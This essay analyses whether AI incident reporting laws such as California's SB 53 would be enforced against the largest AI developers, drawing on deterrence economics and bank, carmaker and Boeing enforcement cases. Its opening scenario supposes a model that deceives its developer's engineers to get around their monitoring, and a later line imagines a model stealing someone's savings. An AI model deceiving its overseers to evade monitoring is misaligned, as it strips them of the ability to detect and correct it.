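# Would AI Incident Reporting Laws Be Enforced Against the Largest AI Companies?

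## What a reporting duty is and how it is enforced

An incident reporting duty is a legal requirement to tell a public authority, within a set time, that a specified kind of harmful or dangerous event has happened. American makers of medical devices, for example, must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to their regulator. Between 2024 and 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union wrote duties of this kind for the developers of the most capable AI models. Such a duty depends on an authority able and willing to punish companies that ignore it. Some of the companies under the new laws are so large, and so important to the economy and to governments, that a serious punishment might also hurt people who did nothing wrong. It is an open question whether governments would still enforce the duties against these companies.

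Suppose a California developer discovers that one of its models, outside any test, has been deceiving the company's engineers to get around their monitoring, and that this has materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53, a state law of September 2025, makes that a critical safety incident. The developer has 15 days to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the copy of the law in the AGORA database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Suppose also that the deadline passes and the company has told nobody.

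### From silence to penalty

Enforcement is not automatic. The event has to meet the statute's definition, the authority has to learn of it, and somebody has to investigate. Somebody with the legal power to sue has to bring a case. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) can sue over a missed report. A court or settlement then has to impose a sanction, and the sanction has to change what this company, or others like it, will do next time. A fine that the company treats as a cost of business would not do that.

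The company sees the event first, so it is also the first to decide whether the event meets the definition. If its lawyers conclude that the deception did not "materially" increase the risk, they file nothing. An official who disagrees a year later has to establish both what happened and that the increase in risk was material.

Enforcement can stall at any of these points, even when the offence is publicly visible. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, where anyone can notice a finished trial with no results. According to *Reporting bias in clinical trials*, sponsors had built up more than $5 billion in potential fines by 2022, but the two responsible agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had rarely acted. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and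 results reporting policies* reports that the NIH has since sent over 300 letters about possible noncompliance and the FDA has begun to post its notices online.

### How silence comes to light

A chemical spill leaves dead fish downstream, but a company's failure to report an AI incident leaves nothing outsiders can see, and the logs and messages that would prove the offence are on the company's own servers. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so an investigator has to show both what happened and when the company knew. Journalists cannot check whether a report exists, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES will produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Members of the public can also file reports, which Cal OES may review but is not required to.

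Medical device manufacturers, which have 30 days to report, give some idea of how companies behave under a comparable deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date the report arrived. According to the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% of reports were on time and 13.6% were late, and two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Almost one report in six had no valid date. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports. The researchers could not tell why companies were late, and their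 data exclude events that were never reported.

The closest measurement of concealment comes from research on corporate fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which followed the Enron scandal of 2001, as a natural experiment. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After it collapsed, new auditors, reporters and short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) searched those companies' books for fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales assumed that Andersen's clients had cheated no more often than other companies, and found support for this in the earlier record. Any extra fraud from before the collapse that came to light among those clients therefore implied similar undetected fraud elsewhere. Their best estimate is that 33% of corporate frauds come to light in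 normal times, with a range of 24% to 45%. This is an upper bound, since even hostile scrutiny misses some fraud. Nearly all the frauds are alleged, because companies settle before a verdict. Failing to report an AI incident is different from defrauding shareholders, but in both cases the party that hides the facts also controls the evidence.

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales read some 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, and auditors in 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices the stock market, did so in 7%.

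Victims can also report an incident, but only if they know AI was involved. A person whose savings a model has stolen may see only a theft. Officials can get evidence directly with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, but they need a reason to issue one, so it usually comes after somebody else has talked. If the developer stays silent, that person would most likely be an employee. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases of fraud against employers, found that tips exposed 43% of the cases and that more than half of the tips came from employees. These findings apply only partly to AI incidents, because the defrauded employers wanted the fraud exposed and a company hiding an incident would not. Of the employers that did not go to the police, more than a third gave fear of bad publicity as a reason,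 and a company with an embarrassing incident of its own would feel that fear more strongly.

In the 2009 study, 82% of the named employee whistleblowers alleged that their companies had fired them, forced them out or significantly altered their duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Health care workers can often claim 15% to 30% of what the government recovers from a fraud on public funds, and employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in all others. The economists found no effect from the legal protection that Congress gave whistleblowers after Enron. SB 53 takes the same approach, banning retaliation against safety staff who go to the attorney general but offering them no share of the penalty.

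### When a penalty deters

The standard account of whether breaking the law pays is more than half a century old. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

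where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value that the offender puts on a given income. With probability p the offender keeps the income less the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of it. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, U(Y) is simply Y, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Now write G for the gain, the amount by which Y exceeds what obeying the law would have brought, and F for the punishment. The penalty deters when

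p × F ≥ G.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies this reasoning to firms. If a firm has a 25% chance of paying a $4,000 fine, the expected fine is $1,000, so the firm will spend $700 on a precaution that keeps it within the law.

A developer that stays silent gains G, the amount it avoids losing to lawsuits, departing customers or a postponed release. Suppose managers estimate G at $3 million and the maximum fine, F, is $10 million. If they see a 20% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $2 million and silence costs less than reporting. At 30% the two cost the same, and above that reporting costs less. SB 53, however, caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. Under that cap, the company would come out $2 million ahead by staying silent even if the authority caught every offender.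 Because the probability of paying, p, cannot exceed 1, p × F can never reach G when F is below G, however many inspectors or whistleblowers there are.

In the formula, p is the chance that every step of enforcement succeeds. Suppose the chance of discovery is one in three, as with corporate fraud, and the chances of opening an investigation, bringing a case and winning it are a generous 80% each. Then p is about 17%, and F would have to be nearly six times G.

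Becker also noticed that detection is expensive, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, raising the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 lets the chance of detection fall from 25% to 10% with no loss of deterrence. A statutory cap prevents this once the fine reaches it, because any further drop in the chance of detection then lowers the expected penalty.

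For a company, F includes every loss that follows from exposure, such as private lawsuits and lost trust, so a small statutory fine does not by itself prove that the company gains by staying silent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales point out in their later study that managers who own little of the stock might break the law even when it costs the company more than it gains. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's release, for example, has a different G from the company's.

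### Kinds of sanction

Most reporting laws rely on fines. A civil penalty is money paid to the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction, while a criminal fine follows a conviction. Some fines grow with time. The penalty for withholding clinical trial results is $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million per study after a year, so a sponsor who has already missed the deadline still has a reason to report.

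An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Its cost has no fixed ceiling, since an order to withdraw a product costs the company whatever that product earns. Suspending a permit has a similar effect, but SB 53 does not license AI developers, so there is no permit to suspend. Courts and prosecutors can also make a company accept an outside monitor, an independent person or firm that checks its conduct from inside for several years. A monitor mainly raises p, because someone independent of management will be there to see the next incident. Prosecuting individuals, with prison as a possible result, changes the incentives for the manager with the bonus, but it requires proof of what a particular person knew.

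In its manual for federal prosecutors, the Justice Department calls deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements an "important middle ground" between a criminal conviction and no charge. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and drop it later if the company pays and meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge in court. The department discusses both under "collateral consequences", meaning the harm that punishing a company does to innocent workers, customers and investors, or to markets.

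### What size changes

Fear of that harm is one way size protects a company. A company is too big to fail if its collapse would be so damaging that a government would feel forced to prevent it. "Too big to jail" is the accusation that prosecutors spare large companies because they fear the collateral consequences. The ideas are separate, since a government can rescue a bank and still convict it, but the Los Angeles Times linked them in *Some banks have become too big to prosecute, attorney general says*, when Eric Holder, then US attorney general, testified to the Senate in March 2013. Holder said that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the national or even the world economy. FRONTLINE, the American documentary series, quoted him as saying that their size "has an inhibiting impact". Two months later he retreated and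 told lawmakers that no bank was above the law (Breslow, 2013). Critics had already made the "too big to jail" accusation over HSBC, a British bank that settled a money-laundering case in 2012 without a conviction.

A fine that is small relative to revenue protects a company in a different way. SB 53 penalizes only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and for the smallest of these the $1 million cap equals 0.2% of that revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. Becker's condition does not include revenue, but G tends to grow with revenue. A week's delay costs a company with $500 million a year up to $10 million in sales, and a company with $50 billion up to $1 billion, though the cap is the same for both. Nobody worries that a $1 million fine will bring down a large AI developer, but penalties big enough to deter one do raise that worry. This makes the largest companies hard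 to punish, because a cautious prosecutor will choose a penalty they can ignore.

Political influence can protect a company by swaying the officials who write and enforce the law. Most US state attorneys general have to win elections, legislators can rewrite a law or cut the budget of the office that enforces it, and a government that relies on a company's products has reasons to be lenient with it. SB 53 already has a related exception, for cases where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a developer. Influence is also the hardest of these protections to document, because decisions not to investigate, like unfiled reports, leave little trace.

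Large companies also attract more scrutiny. Journalists prefer large targets. When Dyck and his co-authors weighted the 216 frauds by what companies and their agents paid in fines and settlements, the media's share of discoveries rose from 13% to 24%, and reporters who broke such stories were more likely than their colleagues to move to better jobs. Law firms search for misstatements whenever the share price of a big listed company drops sharply, because such a company can pay. Ability to pay also matters to deterrence, because a firm with $5 million can lose only that much to a $50 million fine, whereas a rich company would pay the full amount. These pressures bear most heavily on companies with listed shares. If a privately held developer kept an incident to itself, there would be no drop in a public share price to alert law firms.

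## Banks and the fear of prosecuting them, 2002 to 2025

American prosecutors became wary of charging large companies after the fall of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. When Enron's troubles became public in 2001, Andersen told its employees to destroy Enron documents. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts that contentious plea talks with the Justice Department broke down, and that prosecutors then charged the whole firm with one count of obstruction of justice. A jury convicted it in June 2002. A firm with a felony conviction may not audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, which was the core of Andersen's business, and clients had begun to leave before the verdict. Within months the firm, which had about 28,000 American employees, had almost disappeared.

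The Supreme Court threw out the conviction three years later, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), because the judge's instructions to the jury "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing" (eDiscovery Law, *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). Hasnas pointed out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the ruling could not bring the firm back. Many lawyers concluded that an indictment could destroy a company even if the charge later failed.

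Samuel Buell, a law professor and former Enron prosecutor, disagrees with that reading. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes him saying that Andersen was "already gravely wounded" by its part in the Enron fraud, and pointing out that the oil company BP and the engineering company Siemens both survived guilty pleas. The Enron scandal and the indictment came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how long Andersen would have lasted without the charge.

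Prosecutors nevertheless began to use deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements much more often. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who built a public registry of federal corporate prosecutions, found only 14 from before 2001, the first in 1992, according to McAdams's review of his book. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, puts the number at fewer than five a year before 2003, more than 40 in both 2007 and 2010, and 101 in 2015. Prosecutors feared another Andersen, but the agreements also let them collect money and impose reforms without risking a trial, and the companies almost always admit that a crime took place. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, counted 497 such agreements from 2001 to 2018 and found that prosecutors had charged individuals alongside the company in only 134 of them, or 27%.

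### HSBC and the warnings of 2012

Banks in the United States already have a duty to report incidents. Federal rules require a bank to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and the public does not see it. As under SB 53, the company itself first judges whether it has to report an event. Because a bank that never examines its transfers will find nothing to report, the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the reports, also requires banks to run an effective monitoring program and makes it a crime to willfully fail to do so.

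*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reproduces the Justice Department's account of HSBC's misconduct. From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American subsidiary put Mexico in its lowest risk category despite evidence of serious money laundering there. It failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate and more than $9.4 billion in purchases of American banknotes. The Sinaloa cartel and other drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the bank. The parent company knew that the Mexican affiliate's controls were weak and did not tell the American subsidiary. Until 2006, HSBC also let about $660 million in payments prohibited by US sanctions pass through American banks. Its affiliates helped customers in Iran and other sanctioned countries strip identifying details from the payment messages,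 and senior compliance officers at the parent company ignored repeated protests from the American subsidiary.

In September 2012 the Justice Department's money laundering section wanted HSBC to plead guilty. On a conference call, its chief told other agencies, including the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, that the department was considering this. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, copying the US Treasury secretary. Osborne warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial contagion, with "very serious implications for financial and economic stability". On a call the next day, the FSA described HSBC as the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even a threat to its American charter could cause a global disaster.

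A guilty plea would have put the bank's charter at risk because it would have required the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator that licenses national banks, to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking it. OCC staff would not rule out a hearing. The disaster the British feared therefore depended on a decision that an American official had not yet made and could have made in the bank's favor. David Cohen, a Treasury under secretary, testified in 2013 that the Justice Department had asked the Treasury for an estimate of the danger and that the Treasury had replied that it could not offer any meaningful assessment.

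On November 7 Eric Holder, the attorney general, joined a meeting where his department offered HSBC's executives a deferred prosecution agreement. Officials called it a take-it-or-leave-it offer and wanted it ready to announce within a week. Talks went on for another month, and the bank won changes. The first version voided an executive's bonus for the whole year if the executive received a failing compliance score. The final version covered only senior executives and allowed, but did not require, the bonus to be voided for a failing score.

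Under the agreement of December 11, 2012, HSBC admitted the violations, and prosecutors filed four felony charges but deferred them for five years. The Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* lists a forfeiture of $1.256 billion, tighter compliance obligations and an outside monitor. HSBC also paid $665 million in civil penalties to the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *HSBC to Pay $1.9 Billion, Gets Monitor and Prosecution Deferred*. Prosecutors charged none of its employees. One analyst estimated that the total, about $1.9 billion, equaled five weeks of the bank's income.

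The monitoring had some value. A federal judge, John Gleeson, insisted that the court receive summaries of the monitor's reports, which is why the public knows what they contained. *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) recounts that several years in, the monitor was still finding inadequate compliance, outright resistance to reform, and further "instances of potential financial crimes". The department did not revive the charges, and the agreement expired in December 2017.

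Holder testified to the Senate on March 6, 2013, that some banks were difficult to prosecute and that their size inhibited "resolutions that I think would be more appropriate". In effect, he admitted that the department had settled for less than it thought right. He retreated on May 15, telling the House Judiciary Committee that people had misconstrued him and promising to bring any case that prosecutors could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. But he still listed harm to innocent people among the factors that prosecutors must weigh.

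The committee's Republican staff concluded that Holder had misled Congress, because HSBC had admitted the facts and the department's own specialists had wanted a plea. Their report deserves some caution because it is the work of one party's staff investigating the other party's administration, and the committee never formally adopted it. The Justice Department handed over no documents, so the staff relied on Treasury emails that relayed what Justice officials had told other agencies. Those emails are good evidence of who gave warnings and when, but the staff inferred the motive for the final decision from the timing. Holder's first testimony supports that inference.

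State officials complicated the department's choice. In August 2012 the New York Department of Financial Services, a state regulator, settled on its own with Standard Chartered, another British bank, while federal agencies were still investigating the same conduct. Treasury emails describe federal prosecutors and regulators rushing to finish the HSBC case at "almost alarming speed" so that New York would not act first again. Treasury's sanctions office had not finished counting HSBC's violations when it accepted the figure that prosecutors had already given the bank. A state regulator with its own power to punish can evidently force federal agencies to act, but the haste may have made the result less thorough.

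### Who gets a conviction, and who survives one

Garrett's registry allows a broader test than the HSBC case of whether prosecutors treat large companies more gently. The newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter summarized the registry in 2017, when it held 3,028 federal settlements from the previous 25 years. Guilty pleas made up 89% of the 2,678 settlements with private companies, most of them small, and 47% of the 350 with large public companies. A public company was about five times as likely as a private one to get a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. Garrett told the newsletter that big companies had asked for this, arguing that a plea would harm them in ways that were hard to predict. He compared the result to giving serious offenders leniency meant for juveniles.

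The gap is large, but the two groups of companies probably differ in more than size. A small firm whose owner committed the crime is a different defendant from a multinational in which one division paid bribes, and these totals do not separate companies by kind of offence or how much they cooperated. The registry also contains only cases that ended in a formal outcome, so it omits investigations of large companies that prosecutors dropped without a public record. Garrett suspects that some non-prosecution agreements remain secret. If large companies obtain more of these, the true gap is wider than the one he measured.

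Garrett also found that fines on public companies were small. From 2001 to 2012 they averaged 0.04% of the companies' market value, and total payments to prosecutors averaged 0.09%. Standard Chartered, for example, made almost $7 billion in pre-tax profit from illegal Iranian transactions, by his account, and paid $674 million in civil and criminal penalties. In Becker's terms, the punishment was about a tenth of the gain, so breaking the law would have been profitable even if the bank had been certain of getting caught.

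In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2012), Gabriel Markoff, then a recent law graduate, used Garrett's data to look for publicly traded companies that a criminal conviction had destroyed between 2001 and 2010. He found none. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from his draft. Of 51 convicted public companies, 36 were still in business and listed on the same exchange, 11 had merged or sold themselves on favorable terms, and four had failed for reasons that Markoff could not reasonably trace to the conviction. He also found that many plea agreements imposed compliance programs, which defenders of deferred prosecution had presented as a special advantage of that approach.

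The study does not prove that prosecutors could have convicted HSBC safely. It counts only listed companies, which excludes Andersen, a partnership. More importantly, prosecutors had chosen which companies to convict. If they spared those they thought fragile, the 51 were the ones most likely to survive. Garrett could find only four bank convictions from 2001 to 2012, none of a bank comparable to HSBC. Even if the 51 had been a random sample, finding no failures among them would be consistent with a true risk of up to about 6%. A prosecutor might accept that risk for a manufacturer but not for a bank whose failure could spread to other institutions.

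Markoff proposed that prosecutors reserve deferred prosecution for cases where a conviction would threaten a company's core business. Andersen could not have audited listed companies as a felon, and HSBC might have lost its charter. In both cases the greatest danger was what a regulator might do after the verdict, and regulators can often decide beforehand not to act.

### Guilty pleas with the consequences removed

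In 2013 prosecutors, with regulators' help, began to demand guilty pleas from very large banks. Garrett told Corporate Crime Reporter that regulators had joined the negotiations and "worked it out so that there are not catastrophic consequences for the company".

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating US sanctions, chiefly by hiding transactions for Sudan. It paid almost $9 billion in total and survived. Garrett's essay on bank prosecutions questions whether even this penalty was severe. The transactions may have totaled more than $190 billion, only $140 million of the payment was strictly a criminal fine, and prosecutors charged no employees, although they had accused senior managers of condoning the scheme. Still, the financial system did not collapse when a globally important bank became a convicted felon, which weakens the case that Osborne and the FSA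 had made for HSBC two years earlier.

Most of the big banks convicted up to then were foreign. Garrett found that foreign companies were generally more likely to plead guilty. In the University of Virginia's *Law Professor's Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*, he suggested that they might worry less about the consequences in the United States or might have committed worse crimes. A government may also find it easier to punish another country's largest companies than its own.

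In May 2015, five banks, including the American banks JPMorgan Chase and Citicorp (the Citigroup subsidiary that owns Citibank), agreed to plead guilty in cases arising from the manipulation of currency markets. A felony conviction would normally have taken away certain privileges under securities law, such as a fast route to selling new shares and bonds. The Securities and Exchange Commission immediately waived several of these penalties, over the dissent of Commissioner Kara Stein. The banks still paid large fines and bore the stigma of a conviction, but the government had in effect removed the collateral consequences that it had once given as its reason for not prosecuting.

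The waivers made prosecution possible but also milder. Three of the five banks had already settled criminal cases in recent years. UBS, a Swiss bank, had breached a 2012 agreement and paid $203 million for the breach, far less than the other banks agreed to pay over the currency cases. Such leniency may also affect what investigators learn. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Werle modeled the incentives of a firm that is too big to jail and found that it has less reason to cooperate with the government.

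The pace of enforcement also depends on which administration is in office. Garrett found in a 2020 article that corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion in the last twenty months of the Obama administration to $3.4 billion in the first twenty months of the Trump administration, while the number of financial institutions that resolved cases with prosecutors fell from 71 to 17. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because a one-time program of settlements with Swiss banks over tax evasion was ending and a few huge cases swing the totals from year to year. Garrett also found that written policy softened, and that some of this began under Obama.

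By 2024 guilty pleas had become the usual result again. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, counted 75 that year in its *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), compared with 22 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. But Public Citizen reported that the total number of corporate prosecutions had fallen to a record low. For 2025, Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counted 74 resolutions of all kinds, and the government recovered less money than in recent years.

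### Asset caps and TD Bank

Regulators found a sanction that can hurt a large bank without threatening to close it. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve needed no criminal conviction, because it already supervised the bank. The cap lasted until June 2025.

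An asset cap differs from a fine in ways that matter for deterrence. It costs a bank more when the bank has to turn away more business, so it weighs more on a company with more to gain. It stays in place until the bank satisfies the regulator, and the bank can't simply pay to end it. Customers keep their accounts and most employees keep their jobs, so a regulator has less reason to fear the side effects. Wells Fargo's cap lasted seven years, long enough to suggest that the bank either found the repairs very difficult or was slow to treat them as urgent.

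TD Bank, the second bank to receive a cap, had failed at the same duties as HSBC. The bank, which is the American arm of a Canadian group and the tenth-largest in the United States, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2024. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) lists the charges, which included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate monitoring program and to fail to file accurate reports of large cash transactions. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, senior executives held to a "flat cost paradigm" between 2014 and 2023, and the bank did not update its controls to address known risks. TD did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume from 2018 to 2024, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus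 on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported that one drug trafficking group bribed employees and laundered more than $470 million through the bank.

TD's offence included failing to file required reports. The OCC found a "systemic breakdown" in how the bank identified and reported suspicious activity, as quoted by the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. FinCEN noted in its 2024 order that it had already fined TD in 2013 for failing to file suspicious activity reports about a Ponzi scheme run by the Florida lawyer Scott Rothstein, whose transactions passed through the bank in 2008 and 2009. The OCC had brought a parallel case. By the Justice Department's dates, TD's failure to update its controls began within months of those penalties.

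HSBC and TD are the closest precedents for an AI company that does not report. Both banks had a legal duty to tell the government about dangerous events that outsiders could hardly see, and both kept themselves ignorant by spending too little on monitoring. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so an AI developer that keeps few logs, or assigns few people to read them, may likewise never discover an incident it would have to report. Bank regulators can punish inadequate monitoring even if they can't prove that a particular report was due. Their examiners also inspect banks routinely, and they can compare a bank's records with crimes that police uncover elsewhere. Even with those advantages, the failures at both banks lasted for years.

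TD Bank's punishment in 2024 was much harsher than HSBC's. Its penalties came to $3.09 billion, according to Banking Dive, and the OCC capped the assets of its American retail banks at $434 billion. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* notes that the OCC can lower the cap by up to 7% if the bank is slow to comply. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, called TD the largest bank in American history to plead guilty to Bank Secrecy Act program failures. TD kept its charter and stayed open. The cap does not cover the whole group, and American Banker reported that executives gave assurances that TD could still grow through its Wall Street operations and its Canadian business.

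## Manufacturers and a utility that hid safety defects, 2010 to 2026

Bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, but regulators of cars and household goods have no comparable view of factories. They rely largely on manufacturers to tell them when a product turns out to be dangerous, as Cal OES does with AI developers.

### General Motors and Toyota

A carmaker that determines that one of its vehicles has a safety defect has five working days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees recalls. General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, missed that deadline by a wide margin.

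The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine on the road, which also disabled the airbags. GM admitted it had known of the problem for more than ten years (Barajas, 2014, *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects*). In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell from the parts list why newer Cobalts behaved differently. The change came to light through a lawsuit by the family of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who died in her Cobalt in 2010. Their lawyer's expert took old and new switches apart, and the lawyer confronted the GM engineer with the difference in April 2013. GM notified NHTSA in February 2014.

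The five-day deadline runs from the company's own determination that a defect exists, so a company can postpone it if its committees are slow to decide. A 2008 GM training presentation advised employees not to write the word "defect" and to prefer phrases such as "does not perform to design". *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* records that GM admitted, in its settlement with prosecutors, that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it may invite similar delay.

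In May 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million for missing the deadline. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) called this a record, and it was the most the law allowed. GM's revenue in 2013 was about $155 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly two hours of sales. Under the consent order, NHTSA also charged GM $7,000 a day from April 4 until it handed over the written report of an internal investigation. GM delivered the report on June 5, and the daily charges totaled $441,000, or about a minute and a half of revenue.

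Federal prosecutors in New York could go beyond the regulator's cap. In September 2015 they charged GM with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA, then deferred the charges for three years. GM paid $900 million, admitted the concealment, and accepted an independent monitor to review its safety statements and recall procedures, according to the Justice Department. The payment was 0.6% of GM's 2014 revenue and about a third of that year's profit. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported that prosecutors charged no individuals. The court dismissed the charges in 2018.

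By the time of the agreement, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, but its compensation fund had confirmed 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). The fund's outside administrator accepted looser proof than GM's engineers did. GM's American sales still rose 5.3% in 2014, according to Michigan Public (2015), even as it recalled more than 30 million vehicles. Critics also faulted NHTSA, whose staff had noticed the airbag failures years earlier, for declining to open a formal investigation.

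The US government rescued GM from collapse in 2009 and was its largest shareholder during part of the concealment. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, two months before the recall. The government still brought a criminal charge against GM, though the company avoided a conviction.

Congress responded to NHTSA's small penalty in December 2015 by tripling the cap for a related series of violations to $105 million, although the Obama administration had asked for $300 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised the cap above $130 million. It is still a fixed sum, and $105 million is about six hours of sales for a company with GM's revenue. SB 53 has the same weakness, with a much lower cap of $1 million per violation.

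Toyota had reached a similar settlement eighteen months before GM. Some of its cars accelerated when floor mats trapped the pedal or when the pedal itself stuck. In 2009 the company assured the public that it had dealt with the cause, while hiding the sticking pedals from NHTSA. In March 2014 it accepted a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $1.2 billion, about 0.5% of a year's revenue and roughly 7% of a year's profit. NHTSA had already fined Toyota a total of about $66 million, with each penalty at or near the legal maximum. In both cases, the regulator that was owed the report could impose only a small fraction of what prosecutors obtained for the fraud.

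### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing, the largest American aircraft maker and a major military contractor, misled its regulator about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down in some conditions. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX learned that MCAS worked at much lower speeds than the company had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He and a colleague did not correct the record with the FAA group that sets pilot training, and the group left MCAS out of its July 2017 report. Airlines could therefore train pilots for the new model on a computer instead of in expensive flight simulator sessions.

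A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, attributed the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the system (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. This included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about 0.4% of Boeing's 2020 revenue.

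Prosecutors arrived at that figure by estimating what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. The fine therefore equaled the gain (F = G in Becker's condition), and such a fine deters only a company that is certain to be caught. Boeing lost far more, some $20 billion, because regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for about twenty months after the crashes. Without the crashes, Boeing would probably have kept its savings and nobody outside the company would have learned of the deception.

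The families had no part in these negotiations. When a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines victims contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was false. The department later apologized for a "regrettable and inadvertent internal miscommunication". Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, ruled that the department had violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act by not conferring with the families, but that he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

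On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. By July Boeing had agreed to plead guilty, pay a second $243.6 million fine, invest $455 million in compliance and safety, and serve probation under an independent monitor.

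O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. According to Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, he objected that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government could make race a factor in choosing the monitor, and that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice. Lawyers for many of the families had opposed the plea as too lenient. The rejection left Boeing with an agreement it had breached, a signed confession, and a trial date in June 2025.

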